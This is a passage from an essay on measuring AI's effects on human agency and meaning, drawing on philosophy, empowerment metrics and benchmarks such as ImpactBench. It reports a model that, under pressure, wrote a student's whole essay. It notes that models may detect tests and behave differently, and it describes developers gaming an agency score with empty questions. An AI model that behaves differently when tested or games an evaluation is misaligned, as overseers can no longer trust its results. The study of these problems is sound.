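Philosophers have settled these matters very differently. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), John Rawls takes a person's good to be successfully carrying out a rational plan of life. A plan is rational if it follows ordinary principles of good choice, such as preferring the more effective means to an end, and if the person would choose it after careful thought with full knowledge of the relevant facts. It can have almost any content, provided that it is just to other people. Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting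 blades of grass on lawns, and accepts that this is the man's good if a rational plan for him centres on it. Society's role is to supply "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which help with nearly every plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls wants to protect basic liberties partly because they let citizens pursue a wide range of conceptions of the good.

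The economist Amartya Sen objected that some people benefit less than others from the same goods. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more money than a neighbour to get to work. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen looks instead at capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, such as reading, staying healthy or taking part in public life. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. Martha Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), lists ten central capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason and play. She argues that a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. Sen declined to fix such a list and left the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion.

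In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz starts from autonomy, which he defines as being part author of one's own life. It requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who has hardly any autonomy despite his many choices, because he can decide little more than when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, though he denies that these can all be ranked on a single scale.

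Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) separates meaning from both happiness and morality. Wolf gives the example of staying up all night to sew her daughter's butterfly costume, which she does out of love and not for her own benefit or from duty. She writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". For Wolf, a person has to love something worth loving and engage with it actively, for instance by creating or protecting it. Someone who loves doing crossword puzzles all day doesn't get a meaningful life that way.

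Researchers who applied these accounts to the tutor would look for different things:

| Account | What counts as helping the pupil | What researchers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | She can carry out a plan that she would choose with full information | Keep many later courses within reach, and tell her what each one requires |
| Sen and Nussbaum | She is really able to use mathematics at work and in daily life | Bring the weakest pupils up to a minimum, including those with no quiet place to study |
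| Raz | She can choose among several worthwhile paths without manipulation | Show her different uses of mathematics, and remove daily "streaks" that keep her practising out of guilt |
| Wolf | She comes to care about something worth caring about, and works at it | Give her time for the mathematics she loves |

They would also disagree about the girl who wants to be a vet. Rawls would ask whether she would keep that aim if she were fully informed. Raz would ask whether she had other good options and whether anyone had manipulated her. Wolf doesn't require that she chose the aim, as long as she loves the work and it is worth doing. All these philosophers think about whole lives, but a study of tutoring might last a year. Whichever account researchers adopted, they would have to rely on signs that appear during the study.

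### Where the advice conflicts

The accounts mostly agree about a pupil who can't do algebra, because all of them imply that learning it would help her. They conflict when time is short. Suppose a pupil has 60 hours left with the tutor before she applies for further courses. If she spends them all on the syllabus, eight courses will accept her. If she spends 40 of them designing her own tiling patterns, which she loves, she will do original, absorbing work, but only two courses will accept her.

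Researchers who followed Nussbaum would build the tutor that keeps to the syllabus. Nussbaum normally leaves people free not to use a capability, but she accepts that schools may compel children to learn, because their capabilities as adults depend on it. Researchers who followed Wolf would have reason to build the tutor that leaves time for tilings. Wolf might still recommend the syllabus, because she treats meaning as one of several things worth wanting. The two approaches conflict sharply only if somebody scores tutors on meaning alone or capabilities alone, which a benchmark could easily lead people to do.

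Rawls and Wolf disagree even when people have plenty of time. A young man who has considered every alternative might want to spend his evenings on number puzzles for the rest of his life. On Rawls's account, a program that supplied him with excellent puzzles would serve his good, but on Wolf's it would add no meaning to his life, though it might make him happy.

To apply Wolf's account here, someone has to judge that the puzzles are worthless. She says the person's own opinion has no special authority, but she offers only "the most abstract sorts of advice" about how to get a meaningful life. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes her later definition, which requires active and at least somewhat successful engagement in projects of positive value, and notes that she leaves "positive value" relatively unspecified. Evers (2017) argues in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics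 of value* that counterexamples to purely subjective accounts don't show that meaning requires objective value. A researcher who wanted to score systems on meaning would have to take a side in this dispute or let each person's considered judgment decide, which would bring the measure close to Rawls's account again.

### Counting options in bits

Some computer scientists avoid judging people's ends by measuring only how much a person can do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the most information that a line can reliably carry. Here the action is the message and the later state of the world is what arrives:

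E = max I(A; S′), taken over all distributions p(A)

A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(A) is the probability of each action. The mutual information I(A; S′) measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about S′. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H(S′) is the uncertainty about S′, in bits, before the action is known, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The formula uses the p(A) that maximizes this information, because habits would otherwise distort the measure. For example, a pupil who always picks the same course gives no sign of what else she could have picked.

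Suppose the pupil who keeps to the syllabus can get into any of her eight courses by choosing it. If she chose each equally often, the uncertainty about which course she would take would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Her choice would remove all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. With the tilings she has two courses, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Unreliable control reduces empowerment. If the admissions office sent her to the wrong course one time in ten, her 1 bit would fall to about 0.53 bits.

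*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". The pupil has 1 bit whether the two remaining courses are the ones she wanted most or the ones she would hate. Empowerment can even be higher in the worse situation. Eight nearly identical courses in data entry give 3 bits, while a choice between nursing and carpentry gives 1. Raz's man in the pit would also have high empowerment if he had enough distinguishable ways to scratch his ear.

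Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this can lead an assistant badly astray. In their example a person has three steps and four possible goals, and a robot chooses between two arrangements:

- The robot blocks the goals and lets the person flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
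- The robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or no goal. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches, and the person can't reach any goal. Heitzig helped devise a rival measure, and the paper discloses that an AI model carried out the derivations, but anyone can check this count by hand.

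The rival measure is individual power. In its simplest form, it adds up the probabilities that the person would reach each goal on a list if they tried, then takes the logarithm. The arrangement with four reachable goals scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the switches get the lowest possible score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which ruled out cases like the useless switches. The rankings by empowerment and by goal attainment still had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But individual power needs a list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising it could raise the score by manipulating which goals are on the list.

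Empowerment involves a similar choice, though it is easier to overlook. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control, so whoever sets the sensor decides which ends count. If the sensor registers only the goals, for example, the seven switches add nothing to the agent's empowerment.

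It also matters whether the pupil knows her options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. If eight courses would accept her but she thinks only two would, her empowerment is 3 bits in the first sense and 1 bit in the second. A tutor that told her about the other six would help her without changing which courses would accept her.

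The measure still has some use as a warning. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. A fall from 3 bits to 1 is a good reason to ask what the pupil has lost, but it can't show that she is worse off.

### Recording reasons as well as choices

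*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead puts more content into the model. It proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which represent values together with the social practices behind them and the reasons that preference rankings leave out.

Plain text has room for reasons but no rules for how they fit together. Suppose that a developer instructs a system to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home examination. The system could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction would support any of these. Edelman and colleagues propose several kinds of added structure, which can be combined:

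- A rule about what can count as a value. For example, a value might have to be part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- A link to practice. A norm might count only if a community really accepts it, and a value only if it came from grappling with a moral situation.
- A test of fitness. Honesty proves useful to many people in many circumstances, while a passing taste does not.
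- A test of improvement. A new value might have to correct an older one or explain how two of them fit together. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, may come to see respect for the listener as the reason for both.

For a hypothetical pupil who often asks the tutor for complete answers late at night, the three kinds of record might look like this:

| Kind of record | What it would contain |
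|---|---|
| Preference ordering | Complete answer preferred to hint |
| Plain text | "Be helpful and encourage learning" |
| Thick model | When stuck, she looks for the step that lets her carry on alone. She cares about this because she wants to check her own calculations as an electrician. She asks for complete answers mainly when tired, and regrets it the next day. |

The thick record gives a developer a reason to have the system offer the student a hint at midnight, and suggests what the system should do when she moves on to physics. But the record could be wrong. If the system only guessed that she regrets getting the answers, it would be overruling her based on that guess.

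One working method collects records of roughly this kind. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews drew out what people attend to when they choose their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive, and the researchers treated these criteria as the values. Asking people to rank the possible replies would probably have divided them, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life". Edelman and colleagues also cite a formal account by London and Heidari that defines well-being by capabilities instead of preferences, to separate trivial help from help that advances a person's life plan.

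Edelman and colleagues' approach restricts what people can value more than their comparison to a grammar suggests. A grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they talk about, whereas a rule that excludes wealth because it is only a means conflicts with the view of a man who thinks a good life consists of building a fortune. They also want to exclude ideological slogans, but they admit that "Family Values" can be shorthand for a complex position, so someone has to decide when it is. Their evidence is also thin. They compare the actual failures of existing methods, such as compulsive scrolling, with what thick models might achieve, and they describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical".

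### Whether any specification can capture values

Some critics doubt that a better format would help. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that most alignment methods wrongly assume that a formal object, such as a reward function or a set of principles, can capture human values. It says that optimising towards any such object can't by itself keep a system aligned as the system becomes more capable, acts more independently and meets new conditions.

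Smart and colleagues cite an even stronger claim by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who argued in 2024 that reliable alignment is provably impossible. He argues that people persistently disagree about moral values, and that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions that would later depart from what people want. Good behaviour so far therefore can't establish that a language model is aligned. This argument may be too broad. Infinitely many curves also fit every measurement engineers have taken of a steel beam, but engineers can still build bridges because they understand steel well enough to rule out the implausible curves. Arvan could reply that nobody understands language models that well. But then the obstacle is ignorance about the models, which doesn't imply that people can't describe what they value.

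Smart and colleagues' own doubt is more moderate. They hold that values take their meaning from particular situations and cultures, and that utility maximisation strips this context away. A separate abstract of the paper, credited to Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, adds that nobody can enumerate all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. But Smart and colleagues conclude by asking for richer and more concrete accounts of values, so they can't think that values are beyond description. Their objection does create a difficulty for thick models. The term "thick" is borrowed from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used it for descriptions that include the local setting that gives an act its meaning. A format intended to work in every setting will probably lose some of that local context.

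These doubts weigh more heavily against a specification that a machine optimises than against one that people read. If the tutor's reward function omits sleep, nothing in it stops the system from keeping a pupil up until three in the morning. A teacher who reads a Purpose Statement with the same omission will still send the pupil to bed, because she understands what the statement is for. Rawls thinks nobody should expect a theory of civil disobedience to provide precise principles that immediately decide actual cases. He considers such a theory useful if it identifies the relevant considerations and brings people's convictions closer together. A model of human purpose could be useful in the same way, as long as nobody turns it into a score for a machine to maximise.

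### How much detail a plural model can hold

A model of purpose is plural if people with different ideas of a good life can all use it. Whether more detail makes that harder depends on what the detail is about. Suppose one family wants its son to take over the farm, another wants its son to go to university, and a third wants its son to study scripture. All three could accept a statement that pupils aged 14 to 16 will be able to work out percentages and areas unaided, along with the test and the month that could prove it wrong. At least two of the families would reject "Pupils will devote their lives to mathematics", even though it has far less detail.

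A model can therefore be very specific about beneficiaries, period and evidence with little loss of pluralism, but even a short sentence about ends can exclude many people. The choice of evidence is not fully separate from the choice of ends, because it can introduce an end without stating it. For example, if the test rewards only speed, the researchers have ranked speed above care.

A model of human purpose can include judgments about what is worthwhile without being narrow. Raz requires worthwhile options but thinks a great many different lives are worthwhile. Nussbaum keeps the items on her list general so that each society can spell them out in its own way. Rawls's treatment of saving for later generations suggests how a model for guiding research could leave similar room. His principles rule out extreme savings rates, and a majority vote can settle the rate within the remaining range.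 Similarly, a model of purpose could rule out tutors that make pupils permanently dependent and let each school decide how many hours to spend on tilings.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), another ICML position paper, objects to leaving so much open. It argues that developers should not train models to share the values of a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a devout traditionalist, though they now could, because some values produce thriving societies and others produce failing ones. The objection is partly right, since even a plural model has to exclude some ends. But people with different values also disagree about what thriving is, so anyone who proposes to exclude an end on these grounds must first say which results count as failure.

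A single project can be much narrower than the model that guides a whole field. A tutor designed only for future electricians is compatible with pluralism if other researchers are free to build one for musicians. But if a funder adopted the Purpose Statement for the electricians' tutor as its model for all tutoring research, the musicians would lose their tutor. Gupta's general definition therefore has to specify much less about ends than the Purpose Statements that researchers write under it.

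## Whether effects on agency and meaning can be measured

Gupta wants researchers to report effects on agency and meaning alongside accuracy, but nobody can observe agency or meaning directly. A researcher can count the equations a pupil solves without help, or ask the pupil whether algebra seems worthwhile, but must then argue that the results are evidence about agency or meaning. That argument concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

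The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two conditions from their account. Tests of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other things (discriminant validity). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several further checks, including whether a test covers every important part of its subject and whether it predicts later performance. A test of a pupil's agency could fail any of these:

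| Check | What a test of a pupil's agency would need |
|---|---|
| Content | It covers choosing an aim as well as carrying one out. |
| Convergence | Pupils who do well on it also do well on other measures of agency, such as a teacher's account of how they plan their work. |
| Discrimination | It does not merely pick out the cheerful pupils or the ones who are good at mathematics. |
| Prediction | Pupils with high scores later start and finish more projects of their own. |

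Agency is a contested concept, but so are many of the things that machine learning researchers already measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Even so, they make it hard to dismiss a test of agency as uniquely vague while accepting a test of "reasoning".

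Meaning is harder to test than agency. A questionnaire can record how meaningful somebody's life feels to them, but on Wolf's account a meaningful life must also involve worthwhile activities. Somebody who loves doing crosswords all day would score high without meeting that second condition. Researchers can avoid the problem by claiming to measure only felt meaning, but this leaves out the part that philosophers disagree about.

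There are three kinds of evidence about how AI systems affect people: how a model behaves in test conversations, what people say about it afterwards, and what happens to them over time. Most of the data comes from test conversations because they are by far the cheapest to run.

### Testing one reply at a time

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. The benchmark tests whether a model's replies support that capacity across six dimensions, each with 500 messages that a language model wrote in the role of a user.

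| Dimension | What the simulated user does | Average score of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 30.7% |
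| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision, and argues that it should | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 37.2% |

Each reply starts with 10 points, and a second model, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for faults on a fixed list. In one test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, and wants help working it out for herself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her what the measure might be penalising and suggested a small experiment, and it kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer. It lost 7 points for that, 5 for a method that required no thought from her, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no next step. These deductions total 18, so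 it scored zero, the lowest possible score.

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall. They averaged 60.7% on deferring important decisions, against 21.2% for OpenAI's, and one reached 93.5% on social boundaries. But they had the lowest average of any developer's models on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%, while Meta's averaged 56.2%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is of little use now. Still, the uneven scores suggest that "support for agency" may be several different behaviors, in which case the average of the six dimensions has no clear meaning. If all six measured one underlying quality, a developer that did best on most of them would be unlikely to come last on another.

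The learning dimension does not cleanly separate teaching from instruction following. Its simulated students ask the model not to give the answer away, so a model can lose points just by being bad at following instructions. Tutoring is harder when a student begs for the answer.

Sturgeon and colleagues also paid 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement with the average human score was 0.58 for o3, while a typical individual's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32. Agreement between o3 and the human raters was highest on deferring decisions, at 0.72, and lowest on encouraging learning, at 0.29. People apparently agree fairly well about what counts as making somebody's decision for them, and much less about what counts as helping somebody learn.

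### ImpactBench

In October 2025 the MIT Media Lab brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions to plan tests of how AI affects people. Their report, *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, covers reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. It sorts the possible effects into 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger benchmark that the project produced a year later.

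ImpactBench takes 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench. Each metric is for one behaviour that a reader could find in a transcript. A model passes by showing the behaviour in the 460 metrics where it is desirable and avoiding it in the 349 where it is undesirable. One language model wrote three situations for each metric, with a teenage and an adult version of each. A second model played the user for up to six turns, and a third judged whether the behaviour had occurred. With ten models under test, that makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

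The simulated users pressure the model over several turns. For example, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course might demand a direct recommendation, then mention on the third turn that enrolment is about to close. The metric tests whether the model still invites her to weigh her own interests. This pressure reveals failures that a single message would miss. When a student asked for a finished thesis statement and outline, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's ideas. After the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, "ready to paste in". Because of this pressure, the failure rates don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

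Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The corresponding scores were 56.0% and 43.9% for agency and purpose, and lowest for learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. The two scores cover different behaviours, so the gap between them doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful. The metrics on intruding into users' planning are probably faulty, because all ten models failed on all seven undesirable behaviours in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this result needs an audit before anyone attributes it to the models.

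Nineteen outside experts checked part of the work, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. The reported Cohen's kappa is 0.667, which means agreement was two thirds of the way from chance to perfection if chance alone would produce agreement half of the time. These figures probably rest on only 36 cases. A majority needs several reviewers, and only four of the 18 metrics the experts examined had more than one, with nine conversations per metric. The experts also disagreed with one another. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across metrics and was again lowest on helping people learn. In 20 of 33 assessments, the experts thought the conversations tested the metric adequately.

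The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second on both halves. That isn't evidence of favouritism, since it ranked GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, first, but a judge that wasn't being tested would be better.

### How the weights change the ranking

Somebody has to decide how much each metric counts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give every conversation equal weight, and then check what happens if every benchmark has equal weight instead. On desirable behaviour the order of the ten models stays the same. Among the five models that do best at avoiding undesirable behaviour, Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 swap places:

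| Model | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Both schemes are arbitrary. A Stanford taxonomy of harms supplies 109 of the 349 undesirable behaviours, so it makes up 31% of the first score. It makes up 4% of the second, the same as a benchmark that contributes a single behaviour. Neither scheme reflects how much a behaviour matters to the person affected. The same five models lead by a wide margin under both schemes, so the division between them and the rest is more stable than the exact order.

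MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says it will not impose a single weighting or name a best model. But the project's "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary for the public, includes an overall grade, which requires weights. Luna gets a B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+. With equal weights for every benchmark, and for desirable and undesirable behaviour, the two models would tie at 65.4%. A parent choosing a tutor would do better to ignore the overall grade and look at the learning grade, which is an F for Luna and a D− for Sonnet 5.

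Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge the larger limitation that a model can pass a metric for supporting agency without making anyone more autonomous. None of the 48,540 conversations involved a user.

### What people say, and how they are weeks later

People tend to judge AI advice favourably. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and found it warmer and more effective. However, they were judging only the text and didn't have to live with the consequences of the advice.

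Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem of their own with health, work or relationships. For these people, the researchers randomly varied whether the model had detailed safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it knew personal details about the participant, which made eight groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies and interests instead. About 95% of the participants took part in a follow-up two to three weeks later.

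By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even when an automated grader had classed the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of people followed it.

Advice on a personal problem lowered participants' well-being for a short time, but weeks later they were no better or worse off than the hobby group. Participants whose model had access to personal details did report higher well-being than those whose model did not.

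This result would count as a success on a benchmark of how often people act on advice, but as a failure on one of lasting gains in well-being. However, the trial tested only a single 20-minute conversation with a model from 2024, which is little time to change someone's life. It also measured mood and well-being, which can stay the same while agency rises or falls. Acting on advice doesn't show a loss of agency either, since people can follow good advice after thinking it over.

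*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, gave each person more conversations. The researchers asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A survey after one session can therefore mislead, because the same person may answer differently after several more.

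Akbulut and colleagues also included a task that measured reliance on the AI through people's behavior. After the last session, participants had to list plausible new uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the quality of the list. The model's suggestions included some impossible uses, and anyone who accepted those was relying on it too much. This is a much more direct measure of one part of agency than asking people to rate how independent they feel.

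Other longitudinal studies have had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which access to earlier conversations had no effect on social or emotional health, although people came to see the AI more as a friend than a tool. They also cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which people who received flattering advice over time became less satisfied with human company. Transcripts would not have shown these effects, which concern how people relate to others.

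Neither of the two large trials had a group that used no AI. Luettgau's comparison group talked to a chatbot about hobbies, and DeepMind's talked to a model without personal information. The trials can therefore show how one way of using a model compares with another, but not whether participants would have been better off talking to a friend or going for a walk.

### Scoring the person and the system together

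Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations, which test real people and AI systems together and don't take weeks to produce a result.

A useful centaur evaluation needs more than the joint score. Suppose that pupils alone get 40 points out of 100 on a set of algebra problems, the tutor alone gets 95, and the two together get 85. The tutor raised the pupils' score by 45 points, but the pair did 10 points worse than the tutor alone, so anyone who only wants correct answers should leave the pupils out. To find out whether the pupils learned anything, the evaluators also need to test them without the tutor some weeks later and compare their score with that of similar pupils who never had it.

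All four numbers measure effective action, which is only half of agency. The evaluators chose the algebra problems, so the test can't show whether the tutor helps pupils form their own aims. The evaluators could let participants bring their own tasks, such as planning a move or learning a song, and score how far each person got by their own standard. Those scores would be harder to compare, because some people choose easier tasks than others. Randomly assigning participants to systems would solve most of this problem by spreading easy and hard tasks about evenly.

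Testing with people is also expensive, and each system needs its own group because a pupil who has worked through the problems with one tutor has already learned from them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, evaluators need about 400 people per group, so testing ten models would take 4,000 people. A laboratory that trains a new version every week can't wait for a study of that size, and it will go back to simulated users unless it knows that they give misleading answers.

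### A purpose benchmark as one more proxy

One objection is that Goodhart's law applies to a score for agency as much as to any other score. A developer who wanted a higher score could train a model to end every reply with "What matters most to you here?" and then recommend the design course anyway. The judge would count the question as the invitation it checks for, but the learner would soon stop reading it.

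Gaming could also be subtler and unintended. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their metrics and transcripts, so anyone can inspect the criteria and any developer can train on them. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. And if a test of agency stays in use for years, "agency" could come to mean whatever the judge detects, the kind of drift Kalaitzidis describes.

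Part of the answer is to pair opposite metrics. A model that refused every request would avoid most undesirable behaviours but show hardly any desirable ones. The ten models rank almost the same on the two halves of ImpactBench, so none seems to be doing well on one half by doing badly on the other. That is only mildly reassuring, because the models were finished before their developers could train on the benchmark. The designers can also replace the tests. A language model writes the situations, so new ones are easy to produce, and a private set would show whether a model had learned the behaviour or just the examples. New situations don't help when the metric itself is wrong, for example if it gives credit for empty questions, because a model can ask those in any situation.

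Defenders can also argue that optimising for a corrupted agency score might do less damage than optimising for engagement and users' approval, as developers already do. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that worked on the effects of social media, adds that conclusive evidence about those effects came too late, after a generation had grown up with the products. Anyone who waits until a measure's validity is beyond doubt will be late again. This is a good reason to publish imperfect scores as warnings, but it does little to justify training models on them, because the scores stop being useful as warnings once developers optimise for them.

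All of these replies leave the score's connection to people's lives untested. If researchers had regular data on what happens to users, they could notice when a benchmark had stopped tracking those outcomes and repair or drop it.

### A study that would test the connection

Such a study would need several versions of one model that were equally accurate but scored differently on a benchmark for agency. It would randomly assign volunteers to use one of the versions or no AI. Models from different companies would also differ in speed, tone and general ability, and any of these could explain a difference in the results.

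The number of versions matters as much as the number of people. With two versions, the one with the higher score might do better for some unrelated reason. With ten versions, a correlation between score and outcome would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 400 people per version, plus 400 without AI, the study would need 4,400 people, almost twice as many as Luettgau and colleagues recruited. It would also have to last for months, and more people would drop out.

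At the start, each volunteer would describe one or two things they wanted to do, such as passing a course or getting back in touch with a brother. After six months, they would lose access to the model for a month. Interviewers who didn't know which version each volunteer had used would then assess how far the volunteers had got and whether they could carry on alone. Dropping a project would have to count as a success if the person had found a better one, because a model that only helped people stick to their plans would not improve their ability to choose. The study would measure felt meaning with its own questionnaire and report the result separately.

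The researchers would state beforehand what results would count against the benchmark. Suppose they find that each 10-point increase in score goes with a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in people's progress on their own projects. The version that scores 80% should then beat the one that scores 30% by a quarter of a standard deviation, a worthwhile gain. Developers next train on the benchmark and raise the best version's score to 95%, which should bring a further gain of about 0.08 standard deviations. If a second trial large enough to detect that gain finds none, the training has raised the score without helping people make more progress, and the benchmark no longer works as a training target, even though it was a useful measure before developers trained on it.

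No published study comes close to such a trial. However, a project called Florea AI has $3.6 million over three years to design psychologically beneficial AI agents and develop ways of evaluating their effects on users, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. For now, researchers can measure some parts of agency reasonably well, such as what a person can do unaided and whether they accept bad suggestions. For meaning, they have people's own reports, which would not persuade someone who shares Wolf's view of what makes a life meaningful.

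## Combining conflicting rankings of research goals

Even if researchers could measure agency and felt meaning as reliably as accuracy, a funder who can afford only one mathematics tutor would still have to decide which of the three matters most. The people who use the tutor, pay for it or teach alongside it may rank them differently.

### What people ask for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short answers from PRISM, one of the datasets in which many people's ratings were inconsistent. In these answers, English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should always behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than 25% asked for each of the other values.

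People who asked for truthfulness often meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, with sources. Others wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought "political correctness" was hiding. A model that relied on expert consensus would please the first group and irritate the last. People disagreed openly about some other traits. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of those who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or do), 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship.

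The percentages are rough, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. They also give little evidence about Gupta's ideal. Nobody asked for "meaning in life", but the question was about how an AI should behave, not what its purpose should be. Some respondents did express a wish for agency, under a different heading. About 18% objected to AI that tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions.

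In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what people want from language models with what the models provide. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies differed in values. For example, one might lean towards tradition, another towards secular reasoning, and the third might balance the two. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests.

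People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English the models almost always leaned towards secular and individualistic values. Only 41% of the people had scores within the range that the models covered. Most people's scores were near the middle, but a balanced reply would not necessarily suit them, because the scores are averages. Somebody who chose the traditional reply to half of the requests and the secular reply to the rest would also score near the middle.

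The survey also revealed a problem that arises before anyone combines people's preferences. Developers usually have a model write a few replies and ask people to pick one, so people can choose only from the options they are given. Suppose a grieving man would like a reply that draws on his faith, but all four replies are secular. His choice will then record which secular reply he dislikes least. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

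### A vote that goes round in circles

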